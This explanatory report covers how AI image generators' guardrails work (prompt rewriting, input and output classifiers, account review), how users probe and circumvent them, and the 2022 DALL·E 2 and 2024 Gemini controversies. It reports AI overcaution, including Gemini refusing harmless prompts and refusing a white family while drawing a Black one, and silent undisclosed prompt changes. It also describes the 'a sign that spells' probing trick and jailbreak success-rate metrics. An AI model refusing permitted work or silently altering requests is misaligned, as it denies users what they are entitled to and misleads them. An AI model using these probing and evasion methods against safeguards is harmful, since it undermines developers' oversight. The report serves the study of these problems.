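# How users test and get round the guardrails of AI image generators, and how developers can anticipate it

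## What are the guardrails of an image generator, and what counts as getting round them?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Users can also add photographs or drawings to the prompt. An image takes a few seconds to make, or a minute or two if the request is complicated. Many people use these generators inside a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the newest version of its image generator, reports 4 billion new images a week across the company's products.

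A guardrail is any rule or mechanism that limits or changes what an image generator produces. Some guardrails in commercial generators block an image entirely, such as a sexual picture of a real person. Others fill in details the user left out, such as what a firefighter looks like when the prompt is just "firefighter". Users test both kinds. Judging whether a test got round a guardrail requires knowing where the guardrails are and what the developer's policy allows.

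### From prompt to picture

Image models learn from enormous numbers of pictures and their accompanying text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the company trained the image side of GPT-4o on online images and text together, so that the model learned how pictures relate to words and to each other.

Most image generators use one of two designs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. An autoregressive model builds the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. OpenAI's older DALL·E series used diffusion, but the company switched to an autoregressive model in March 2025, as it explained in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and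 safeguards.) The switch mattered for safety because the new model could alter a user's photograph, so OpenAI had to consider the risks of uploaded images as well as text prompts.

Neither design has a step where the model looks up a rule. Its output depends on its training and on the text and pictures it receives. So developers put many of their guardrails before and after the model.

### One request, followed through

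OpenAI's documentation for developers includes a harmless sample request: a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. It can serve as a tracer through the company's 2026 safeguards, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026 lays out layer by layer. (Images 2.6 followed in November, with a card of its own.)

The first guardrail is filtering the training data, which happens long before anyone types a prompt. OpenAI does this to reduce personal information, and it uses classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, to keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. But filtering misses some unwanted pictures, and a model can combine things that it saw only separately.

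In ChatGPT, a chat model receives the request first. It works under instructions the user doesn't see, and it also rewrites the prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide tells developers that the chat model revises prompts automatically to improve results, and shows a revised version of the prompt about the cat and the otter. The original left it unclear which animal had the scarf and didn't ask for a heartwarming style. In the revised version, the otter is wearing the scarf, both animals are cute and friendly, and the style is heartwarming. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page describes the same practice, under that name, for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The changes in this example are innocuous, but the same mechanism can add an ethnicity to the description of a person, and developers have used it that way to make generators show a range of people.

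Next, the system can refuse the request. In the 2025 system, the chat model could decline to call the image tool. The 2026 cards describe dedicated checks at this point. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, describes safety classifiers, and the September card describes policy checks that run on a language model.

A request that gets through then goes to the input check. There, a separate model reviews all text and uploaded pictures. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and trains it to reason about content policy. The September system also analyzes the prompt and uploads together. This makes sense for edits, because a holiday photo and a short instruction can each look innocent but together amount to a request for a fake nude.

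The generator's own training can also act as a guardrail. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing, to turn a violating request into a safe picture. On prompts written to provoke violations, 22% of the standard mode's images broke policy before any check removed them, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI plausibly credits the training for the difference, but the modes differ in other ways, such as thinking mode's ability to search the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the training.

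The same safety reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This output check is the only layer that examines the picture itself, and it can catch forbidden content produced by an innocent-looking prompt.

The last layer acts on accounts. OpenAI describes it most fully for biological misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers check conversations afterward, and the company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. OpenAI also recommends that outside developers attach a scrambled identifier for the user to every image request. A reviewer who can see a user's history can notice forty near-identical attempts that each looked unremarkable alone.

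Some requests skip part of this route, because a developer can send a prompt straight to the image model without going through a chat model. According to the moderation part of OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the company filters all prompts and images, but developers may choose a less restrictive setting. The same generator can therefore have different guardrails depending on how a request reaches it, and a test result means little unless the tester states which route they used.

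### Prohibitions and defaults

The kinds of image OpenAI prohibited in March 2025 included erotic imagery, extremist propaganda and pictures that promote self-harm. The company also added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist. Many prohibitions depend on context. For example, a user could request a hateful symbol in an educational or critical picture, but not in one that praised an extremist cause.

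Developers also change what they prohibit. With DALL·E, OpenAI had tried to block every image of a public figure. With the 2025 model, it let users depict adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and offered those figures an opt-out. That week, OpenAI's head of model behavior explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a shift from blanket refusals to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

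A default fills in what the user left open. Another of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a children's book drawing of a veterinarian listening to a baby otter's heartbeat, but doesn't specify the veterinarian's face, gender or skin color. If the developer sets no rule for these details, the model will follow patterns in its training data. In OpenAI's tests with prompts such as "a doctor", 90% of the individuals that DALL·E 3 drew counted as white, against 67% for its 2025 successor. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the model to reflect a relevant range of possibilities when the user leaves such details open. If the user does specify them, OpenAI expects the model to obey, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

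The practical difference, then, is that a more explicit prompt should override a default and should never override a prohibition.

People therefore test prohibitions and defaults differently. One forbidden picture shows that a prohibition failed, but one picture of a white veterinarian shows almost nothing about a default, because nearly any policy could produce it. Testing a default takes either many images from the same prompt (OpenAI generated 20 for each) or a paired test, which is two requests that differ in a single feature. A paired test, such as asking for only white people and then for only Black people, can also expose an uneven prohibition if the generator draws one group and refuses to draw the other.

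### Three ways to fail

A guardrail fails most visibly when a forbidden image gets through. It also fails when the system refuses an image the policy allows, or changes the request without telling the user.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of 4,600 harmless and 1,785 unsafe prompts for image generators, defines it slightly differently, as excessive caution toward prompts that pose no real safety risk. A refusal can meet the second definition but not the first. At the March 2025 launch, for example, OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children. Refusing a parent who wanted to brighten a birthday picture was therefore correct under OpenAI's policy but excessive by the benchmark's standard, because the request posed no danger.

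If the person in the photograph was a young-looking adult, stopping them from editing their own portrait because the classifier labelled them a child would be a true over-refusal. OpenAI accepted such errors on purpose when it tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In its test, about one in five "photorealistic child" labels was wrong, but the classifier missed only 3% of the images that should have had that label.

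How often extra caution blocks allowed requests depends heavily on who is asking. OpenAI tested its 2025 system with and without refusals by the chat model. In conversations it had collected from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults before others do, the added refusals cut violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal, the refusal of allowed requests, from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The mistaken refusals seem to be concentrated among allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones, which curious users also like to try.

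Silent changes to a request are the hardest failure to count, because the user gets a picture and no error message. OpenAI's system returns the revised prompt to developers, but whether users see it depends on the app. Producing a tamer picture can be a reasonable response to a forbidden request. In the September 2026 tests, one of the two models produced a safe picture for 77% of the prompts designed to provoke violations, though that figure combines pictures that the system toned down with prompts that would not have produced a violation anyway. Toning down an allowed request is a fault, and the user may attribute it to the model's limited ability.

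### Probing, circumvention and insistence

A developer can find it hard to tell from the logs alone why someone reworded a refused request four times.

Users may be probing, which means making requests to learn where a guardrail lies, whether or not they want the image. Red-teamers do this professionally, and a journalist who compares a generator's answers about two ethnic groups is also probing. Probers can learn from refusals too. OpenAI's system can report to developers whether a block came at the input or the output stage, along with a coarse category such as harassment, but it doesn't disclose the classifiers' scores. OpenAI advises most apps to show end users a generic message.

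A user may instead be attempting circumvention, which means obtaining an image that the developer's policy forbids. This includes getting a forbidden image on the first try with a plain request. Rewording a prompt to get past a mistaken refusal is not circumvention, because the policy allows the image.

That second user is only insisting on something the policy allows. Other examples are a history teacher who wants a hateful symbol in a worksheet about propaganda, and anyone who specifies a character's skin color after the generator defaulted to a different one. Developers who treated this insistence as an attack would be punishing users for the system's error.

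Some cases are hard to classify because the policy itself is vague. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to distinguish gratuitous from documentary violence, or bullying from self-deprecating humor. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether a user who made such a borderline picture got round a rule.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of circumvention is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that yield a forbidden image. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that every such rate depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and that the judge is often a poor substitute for an expert applying the actual policy. For images, the judge is frequently another AI model. Using a different judge can change the rate even when the generator stays the same.

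The number of tries matters at least as much. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) uses ASR-N, a measure under which a prompt succeeds if at least one of N images gets past the checks and shows restricted content. If every image had the same independent probability p of succeeding, the success rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, the rate would be 5% for one image, about 19% for four (ASR-4) and about 64% for twenty.

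Some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. If 5% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 5% however many images the tester generated per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect with 100 harmful prompts to a text model. As they raised the setting that controls randomness, the average success rate of a single try barely moved until the highest values, but the chances of success for individual prompts spread out a great deal. A best-of-several rate therefore can't be calculated from a single-try average. ASR-N is closer than the single-try rate to what a user who keeps retrying would experience.

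Studies also differ on what an attacker has to get past. ASR-N, as defined above, requires an attack to evade both the prompt filter and the check on the finished image. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), in its tests of open-source models, requires only that the prompt pass a text filter and that a judge find at least one resulting image harmful. A product with a strong output check could have a much higher attack success rate under the second definition than under the first.

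When OpenAI tested the standard mode of Images 2.0 with 3,112 hostile prompts, 27 violating images got past both the prompt check and the image check. Those 27 were 3.9% of the violating images the model generated and 0.9% of all the images it generated. Only the 0.9% is an attack success rate. OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so this rate doesn't show how often ordinary requests produce violating images that get past both checks.

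## What happened when image generators were made to show a range of people?

Developers began adding defaults for race and gender because their image models drew a narrow range of people without them. The defaults widened the range in some cases but also introduced a new kind of error. This error became a political controversy in February 2024, after users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted pictures it had generated of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

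### What the models drew on their own

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used Stable Diffusion, whose code is public, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to generate pictures of a "person". Paid annotators labeled 50 images from each. At least 70% of the people looked white in both sets. The DALL·E 2 images showed 70% men and nobody who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, while the Stable Diffusion images showed 66% women.

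Prompts that named a job gave more lopsided results. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and for 72% of the occupations it drew no Black people (37% for Stable Diffusion). The share of women in DALL·E 2's pictures rose and fell with the real share in the American workforce, with a correlation of 0.84, but the model exaggerated the imbalances. Its share of women was within five percentage points of the labor statistics for only eight of 43 occupations. One plausible reason is that a model that favors the most typical picture of a job will show the majority group almost every time.

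OpenAI removed explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data to guard against sexual content, but found that this had unintentionally amplified the model's biases, as *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) points out. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women were overrepresented in the sexual images the filters caught, so filtering them out also led the model to draw fewer women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and relied on narrower ones.

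### DALL·E 2 and the unfinished signs

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI applied it in the system around the model, and only when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after OpenAI applied the technique.

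That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't give either of the percentages behind it. The later percentage can't exceed 100%, so the earlier one was at most about 8%, which fits the other evidence of a narrow default. But a 12-fold rise could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and the resulting product would be very different in each case.

OpenAI didn't explain the technique either, but users worked it out, in one case the same day. Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells* how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E 2 the incomplete prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. When he asked for a person holding a sign but left out the sign's wording, the picture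 showed a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK".

The trick works because the system adds its extra words to the end of the prompt. If the prompt is complete, the model applies an added word such as "black" to the person's appearance, and the user never sees the word. But if the prompt breaks off where the text of a sign should come, the model draws the added word on the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text rarely appears in generated images unless it was in the prompt, so the signs were fairly strong evidence of added words even before OpenAI commented.

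One of Zhang's tests also showed that the system added descriptions of people to prompts where they didn't fit. He asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign, and the caption in the image read "BLACK MALE", although a stick figure has no race.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the practice to New Scientist. When a prompt was "underspecified", the system instructed DALL·E 2 to add a particular race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

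Critics objected to the secrecy and the method. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said that outsiders couldn't judge how much bias the model had inherited without knowing what OpenAI had changed. Sandra Wachter of Oxford called the technique a sticking plaster. Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI had altered users' prompts and left the model as it was.

That last criticism describes the mechanism accurately, so the old pattern should return wherever the extra words are missing. Luccioni and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 in 2023, after the change, and found it the least diverse of three systems. In the fifth of American professions with the highest share of Black workers, that share averaged about 22%. Only 4.5% of DALL·E 2's pictures for those jobs resembled the images that the systems produced for prompts naming Black people, compared with 16.8% for one version of Stable Diffusion.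 The researchers used OpenAI's interface for developers and couldn't tell whether the company was altering their prompts. Perhaps it wasn't, or perhaps the added words had less effect than the 12-fold figure suggests.

### ChatGPT takes over the rewriting

In the fall of 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite users' prompts for DALL·E 3. When a small group of early users had tried a prototype, the people in their images were mostly white, young and female. (DALL·E 2 had tended to show men, so a correction tuned to one model can be wrong for its successor.) In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions of people into the prompts. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT expanded "a portrait of a veterinarian" into several detailed scenes with different people.

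The same rewriting step also enforced prohibitions. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, so a request for a famous basketball star became a request for "a professional basketball player". Users couldn't easily tell whether a rewrite had added details they left out or removed something they asked for.

OpenAI knew that better rewriting was possible. It scored several setups on how well the rewritten prompts matched its idea of good behavior. The scores are only useful for comparing the setups with each other. ChatGPT's original instructions scored 60.8, and the tuned instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, done by a small model trained for the purpose, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions, without the second step, because of trade-offs that included speed and user experience.

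The card also describes side effects. In early versions, ChatGPT sometimes added people to scenes that had none. A prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes produced an image with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman standing among the potato citizens. Added words also affected parts of the image they weren't meant to describe. When OpenAI inserted "Japanese" into a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the park changed too. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian as well.

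Other researchers found similar leakage in DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) analyzed the revised prompts for people of various countries doing everyday activities and found words that the researchers had not written, including "diverse", "traditional", "African" and "Caucasian". The researchers suspect that "traditional" helped to put people in traditional dress. If so, the rewriting introduced a stereotype, although OpenAI used it partly to counter them.

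In *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Baum and Villasenor (2024) found that the phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the diversity wording in DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts. In March and April 2024 they asked for "a group of rich people", and the rewritten prompt began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of 20 images from this request showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and ten images showed little diversity.

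This fits OpenAI's description, in the system card, of a deliberate choice to portray groups more diversely when the user hasn't specified who is in them. But an instruction to be "diverse", which is usable for a picture of eight people, is meaningless for a picture of one. To get a range of individuals, the system has to choose a different description each time, as DALL·E 2's random additions did. Baum and Villasenor generated 20 images of "a successful person", and all 20 showed someone who looked like a young white man. The rewritten prompts had specified tailored suits and city skylines but no race, gender or age. If the generator drew young white men half the time, the chance of getting 20 in a row would be about one in a million.

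The phrase "a group of" can't have been the only trigger for variety, because other single-person prompts also gave varied results. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reported that asking DALL·E 3 for a typical American usually produced images of white, Asian and Black people.

### Three prompts through a simple rewriter

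A rewriter that ignores context will almost inevitably produce the historical errors. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a simple rewriter, in which GPT-4 checks whether a prompt about a person gives a race and a gender, and inserts a random one where either is missing. Suppose an even simpler rewriter considers only whether the prompt names a race and a gender. If the prompt names no race, it adds "Asian", "Black" or "white" with equal chances, and if the prompt names no gender, it adds "man" or "woman" with equal chances.

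| Prompt | What the rewriter adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a firefighter | race and gender | Six equally likely combinations, all plausible |
| a German soldier in 1943 | race and gender | A white man only one time in six |
| a white veterinarian | gender | A white man or a white woman, as the user asked |

The second prompt goes wrong because the rewriter adds a race whenever the user hasn't mentioned one. Someone who types "a firefighter" has left the person's race open. Someone who types "a German soldier in 1943" leaves race out because the army and the year already largely imply it. A rule that searches for race words treats both prompts the same way. The error would also be easy to notice. If the app returned four pictures per request, the chance of at least one Black or Asian soldier would be 1 − (1/3)⁴, or nearly 99%.

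The third prompt is handled correctly if the rewriter checks whether a prompt already specifies a race before adding one. A simpler version that adds a race to every prompt could send the model a request for a "white Black veterinarian". Neither version could refuse to draw a white veterinarian, because both can only add words, so a refusal must come from another part of the system.

Shortcuts tend to prevent some errors and cause others. The published rewriter uses GPT-4 to check whether a prompt mentions a country, nationality, race or ethnicity. "German" counts, so the rewriter would not add a race to the soldier, though it might still make the soldier a woman. But it would also add no race to a present-day German firefighter, so the image would show whatever the model usually produces. It would add a random race to "a pope", because the pope's prompt names no country.

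Even a sensible addition to a prompt helps only if the model follows it. Naik and Nushi found that Stable Diffusion fairly often ignored what a prompt explicitly said. An automatic classifier labelled 60% of its pictures of "a male administrative assistant" as showing women.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the loss of historical accuracy on a larger scale. They compiled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a kind of participant, and labeled the participants' races or genders, helped by GPT-4o and Wikipedia. Human checkers judged about 93% of a sample of the labels correct. The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 to draw the participants, with and without an instruction to show diverse people, and used a classifier to label the faces.

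Without the instruction, DALL·E 3's pictures already showed about 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record, out of seven that the classifier distinguishes. With it, the excess rose to between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on the wording, and accuracy about which groups were present fell from 65% to between 56% and 57%. OpenAI was already rewriting DALL·E 3 prompts, which may have caused some of the errors that appeared without the instruction.

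### Gemini, February to August 2024

Google added image generation to Gemini, formerly called Bard, in early February 2024. The feature used the Imagen 2 image model and could draw people. It attracted little public criticism for about three weeks.

On February 21, social media users began pointing out that Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as people of color, Morris (2024) wrote in *Fortune*. A former Google engineer posted, "It's embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist." Other users shared images of a Black woman as a Founding Father, a pope who wasn't white, and Vikings of various races. According to The Decoder, the prompt "photo of a German soldier 1943" could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms.

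Users also ran informal paired tests. In a screenshot described in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, one user asked for a white family, and Gemini answered that it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race". When asked for a Black family, it drew a young Black man and woman. Gemini can't have been applying the rule it gave, since that rule would have excluded the Black family too. DIGIT, a technology news site, described a similar pair of results, in which Gemini drew a Black king and queen but refused to draw a white couple, and cautioned that the posts could not be verified.

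The only evidence for most of these details is users' screenshots, which can omit earlier messages or attempts that gave ordinary results. The AP could not verify which prompts had produced the best-known historical images. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reported that the magazine couldn't replicate the complaints, but this is weak evidence against them because the test took place on Thursday morning, when Gemini was refusing to make any images. The article also reported that some journalists had seen Gemini refuse requests for images of Black people as well as white people.

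Fox Business ran its own test and reported that Gemini repeatedly refused to show a picture of a white person, saying this would reinforce harmful stereotypes. Gemini also refused at first to show a Black person, but then offered images celebrating Black people's achievements. It would not make the same offer for white people. This supports users' accounts of unequal treatment, but less directly than it seems. The pictures Gemini then showed were of real people such as Maya Angelou and Barack Obama, whom the generator was supposed to avoid depicting, so they may have been existing photographs. If so, the test was more about whether the chatbot would show pictures than whether it would generate them.

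Google responded within days. On Wednesday, February 21, Jack Krawczyk, who managed the product, acknowledged inaccuracies in historical pictures but said that showing a range of people was generally good because people around the world used Gemini. The next day, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

The fullest explanation came from Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, who described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

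Raghavan also wrote that a user who asks for football players may want a range of people, but a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group. By this standard, Gemini was wrong to apply its default of showing a range of people to historical images, where the context already indicated who should appear, and its rejection of the request for a white family was an over-refusal. Whether a developer ought to meet such requests is a separate matter.

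Raghavan wrote of "tuning" but didn't say whether this meant adding words to prompts, training the model differently, or both. The Decoder said Google appeared to be rewriting prompts, as OpenAI did, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated it as fact. General overcaution also doesn't explain why Gemini would refuse to draw a white family but draw a Black one, since a model that was overcautious about race should have refused both. Raghavan confirmed that the two kinds of fault existed, but he didn't explain this difference or confirm any individual screenshot.

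There is some independent evidence of the overcaution. On the day of Raghavan's post, AP found that Gemini declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. The pause on pictures of people was already in force and may explain the refusals, but in one case the chatbot's stated reason was instead to avoid trivializing sensitive topics.

On Tuesday, February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), an NPR report, quotes the memo, in which he also promised changes to launch procedures and more testing, including red-teaming. He intended to relaunch within weeks.

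Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people after six months, on August 28, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* announced that a new model, Imagen 3, would again generate people, at first only for paying users and only in English. It would not generate photorealistic identifiable individuals or minors. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, but gave no results for comparing the new system with the old one.

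### The charge of bias, and a call to publish the rules

Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, accused Google of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, conservative commentators took the historical pictures as evidence that a "woke" agenda at Google was discriminating against white people.

The evidence for this charge is much better on what Gemini did than on what Google wanted. If the paired screenshots are genuine, Gemini treated requests for white people worse than the same requests for Black people, whatever Google intended. The historical errors were skewed the same way, and Pichai himself used the word "bias".

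The evidence about intent is weaker. The most notorious images, such as those of Black Nazi soldiers, fit a rule applied without regard to context better than a political program, since it is hard to see what cause they would serve. Platformer judged from Google's first response that the refusals were a bug, not a policy, and Raghavan's post supported that reading a day later. But the post is Google's account of its own mistake, and Google didn't publish the instructions or pre-launch tests that could have settled the question.

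Platformer defended the aim of showing a range of people but thought it was poorly carried out. A chatbot often has no information about who is using it or what kind of person the user has in mind, so showing several kinds makes it more likely that one will suit. It also offsets the skew of the training data. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people at Google probably hadn't had the resources or time to do it.

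The defense holds up well for the firefighter and the dog walker. It is weaker for the refusals, because a generator can draw a range of people when the user doesn't specify and still follow the request when the user does. It is also weak for the historical images, because Google had ample warning that descriptions could be added where they made no sense. OpenAI had described its potato kings four months before Google's launch, and Zhang's stick figure was already a year and a half old.

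John Carmack, a well-known programmer who works on AI, drew a different lesson. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that developers should publish the guardrails they set through prompts and filters, and "proudly stand behind their vision". He suspected that many were ashamed of theirs.

His proposal makes more sense for defaults than for prohibitions. Publishing the exact wording of a filter against sexual images of real people would help anyone trying to get past it, but publishing a rule that a firefighter may be of any race when the prompt doesn't specify one would not, because users are already free to override it. Publishing the rules would clearly have helped users in both 2022 and 2024. They could have learned what OpenAI was adding to their prompts without asking for pictures of unfinished signs, and a user whom Gemini refused a picture of a white family could have checked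 whether the refusal was Google's policy or a malfunction.

Google later published its aims for Gemini, which went part of the way towards meeting Carmack's request. *Our approach to the Gemini app* lists "Follow your directions" as its first principle and warns that users may therefore create things that others find offensive. It also commits Google to try to explain Gemini's rare refusals. But the page doesn't include the instructions Carmack had asked for, which Gemini receives about drawing people.

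### Rewriting with more information

Blanket instructions to show diversity still overshot in 2025. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) gave five generators plain prompts for five occupations, then repeated the prompts with a request for diversity. Google's Imagen 4 drew ten white chief executives for the plain prompt. With the diversity request it drew none, and 89% of the executives looked Asian. xAI's Grok-2 went from 90% white software engineers to none. Each figure rests on about ten images, so a generator that drew ten white executives out of ten might draw them only 75% or so of the time. But swings from nearly all to none are too large to be chance.

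The same study found that plain prompts to DALL·E 3 produced mostly Asian people, including eight of ten chief executives. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) found nearly the opposite for DALL·E in scientific and technical jobs, where 156 of 1,612 people looked Asian and 21 were other people of color. The two studies used different prompts, and OpenAI may have been rewriting them differently. The default mix of people a generator shows apparently isn't fixed, so a developer can't measure it once and correct it.

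Wan and colleagues tried adding facts to prompts that carried a diversity instruction. Before the image model received the prompt, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added what it found. When it used passages retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy about the racial groups present rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction, and the number of extra groups shown fell to about one per picture. In the worked example, this rewriter can look up the racial makeup of the German army in 1943. However, it needs a lookup for each request, and OpenAI had already declined a slower rewriting setup for DALL·E 3.

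*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting users choose the demographic proportions that images should match. A user who asks for a doctor can select American or worldwide statistics. World-population weights, which OpenAI applied in 2022 without telling users, are another option. A language model retrieves the figures and writes separate prompts for each group in those proportions. The system also saves the original prompt, the percentages and their sources in a file that others can audit, so nobody would have to infer the added words from a sign in an image.

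The method works only when there is a population to look up. For a prompt such as "a happy person", the language model must return zero confidence and no demographic data, so the developer still has to choose a default.

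## Is asking for only white or only Black people a legitimate request?

A default matters only when the user leaves something open. Someone who asks for a picture of only white or only Black people has specified race, so the developer has to decide whether the generator should produce it. There are plenty of innocent reasons to ask, but people with bad reasons can type exactly the same words.

People might send the prompt "smiling white people in a park" for different reasons. A woman might want a picture for her family reunion invitation, and a teacher might want one for a slide about a park that barred Black visitors in the 1950s. A journalist might want to compare the result with that for "smiling Black people in a park". A member of a racist group might plan to add a slogan to the picture in another program. The generator receives the same text from all four and could give them all the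 same picture. In the last case, the harm comes from the slogan, which the generator never receives.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to follow any explicit description. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should have done this when a request named a type of person or specified a particular culture or period.

A developer could instead refuse to select people by race at all. Gemini gave this as its reason for refusing the user who asked for a white family, although it then drew a Black one.

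Another option is to judge by context, which means drawing the picture unless something else in the request points to hatred.

Finally, a developer could require the tool to treat a prompt that names one race the same way it treats a prompt that names another. This rule applies to pairs of requests, so the developer can't use it to decide whether a single request is legitimate.

| Request | Follow the description | Refuse to select by race | Judge by context | Treat groups alike |
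|---|---|---|---|---|
| A white family at a picnic | Draw | Refuse | Draw | Same answer as for a Black family |
| A Black family at a picnic | Draw | Refuse | Draw | Same answer as for a white family |
| An all-white jury in Mississippi in 1955 | Draw | Refuse | Draw | Same answer as for an all-Black jury |
| A crowd of only white people | Draw | Refuse | Probably draw | Same answer as for a crowd of only Black people |
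| A poster for a "white pride" march | Draw | Refuse | Refuse | Same answer as for a "Black pride" march |

The first two rules disagree on every request. Following the description and judging by context clearly differ only on the poster, and even that difference tends to disappear in practice, because a developer who follows descriptions will usually also prohibit hateful images.

Treating requests for white people and Black people equally means drawing both or refusing both, which rules out the mixed answers in the Gemini screenshots. Equal treatment also conflicts with judging the poster requests by context. "White pride" is a slogan of white supremacist groups, while "Black pride" grew out of resistance to discrimination, so a developer who considers context would probably draw the "Black pride" poster and refuse the "white pride" one.

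### Following every description, or refusing them all

Critics of the first rule can object that it makes propaganda easy for racists to produce. A ban on hateful images would block a propaganda poster but not an ordinary picture of a white family to which someone later adds a racist caption. Defenders can reply that refusing the ordinary picture would barely hinder propagandists, who can use a photograph of a real family, and would deny the picture to everyone else.

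It's a good reply for one picture but weaker for a thousand, because a generator, unlike a photo library, can keep producing new families on request. But large volumes show up in an account's history, so a developer can act on them without refusing the woman with the reunion.

A rule against selecting by race is easy to state and, in principle, easy to apply evenly. It also keeps the company from having to decide whose reasons are good enough. The main objection is that a refusal can imply that racial features are offensive. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behavior wrote that the company's earlier guardrails had unintentionally done this by refusing requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian".

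The rule also disadvantages some groups far more than others, because a user who can't name a race has to accept the default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 people generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 from prompts that left race open. For each model, a classifier labeled more than 96% of the people white. If a tool with that default refused every prompt that named a race, white users who typed "a family" would nearly always get people who looked like them, while Black users hardly ever would.

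It would help if the developer fixed the default first, as a defender of the rule could suggest. But if the generator then drew a Black family one time in eight, a Black user would still have to generate eight pictures on average to get one.

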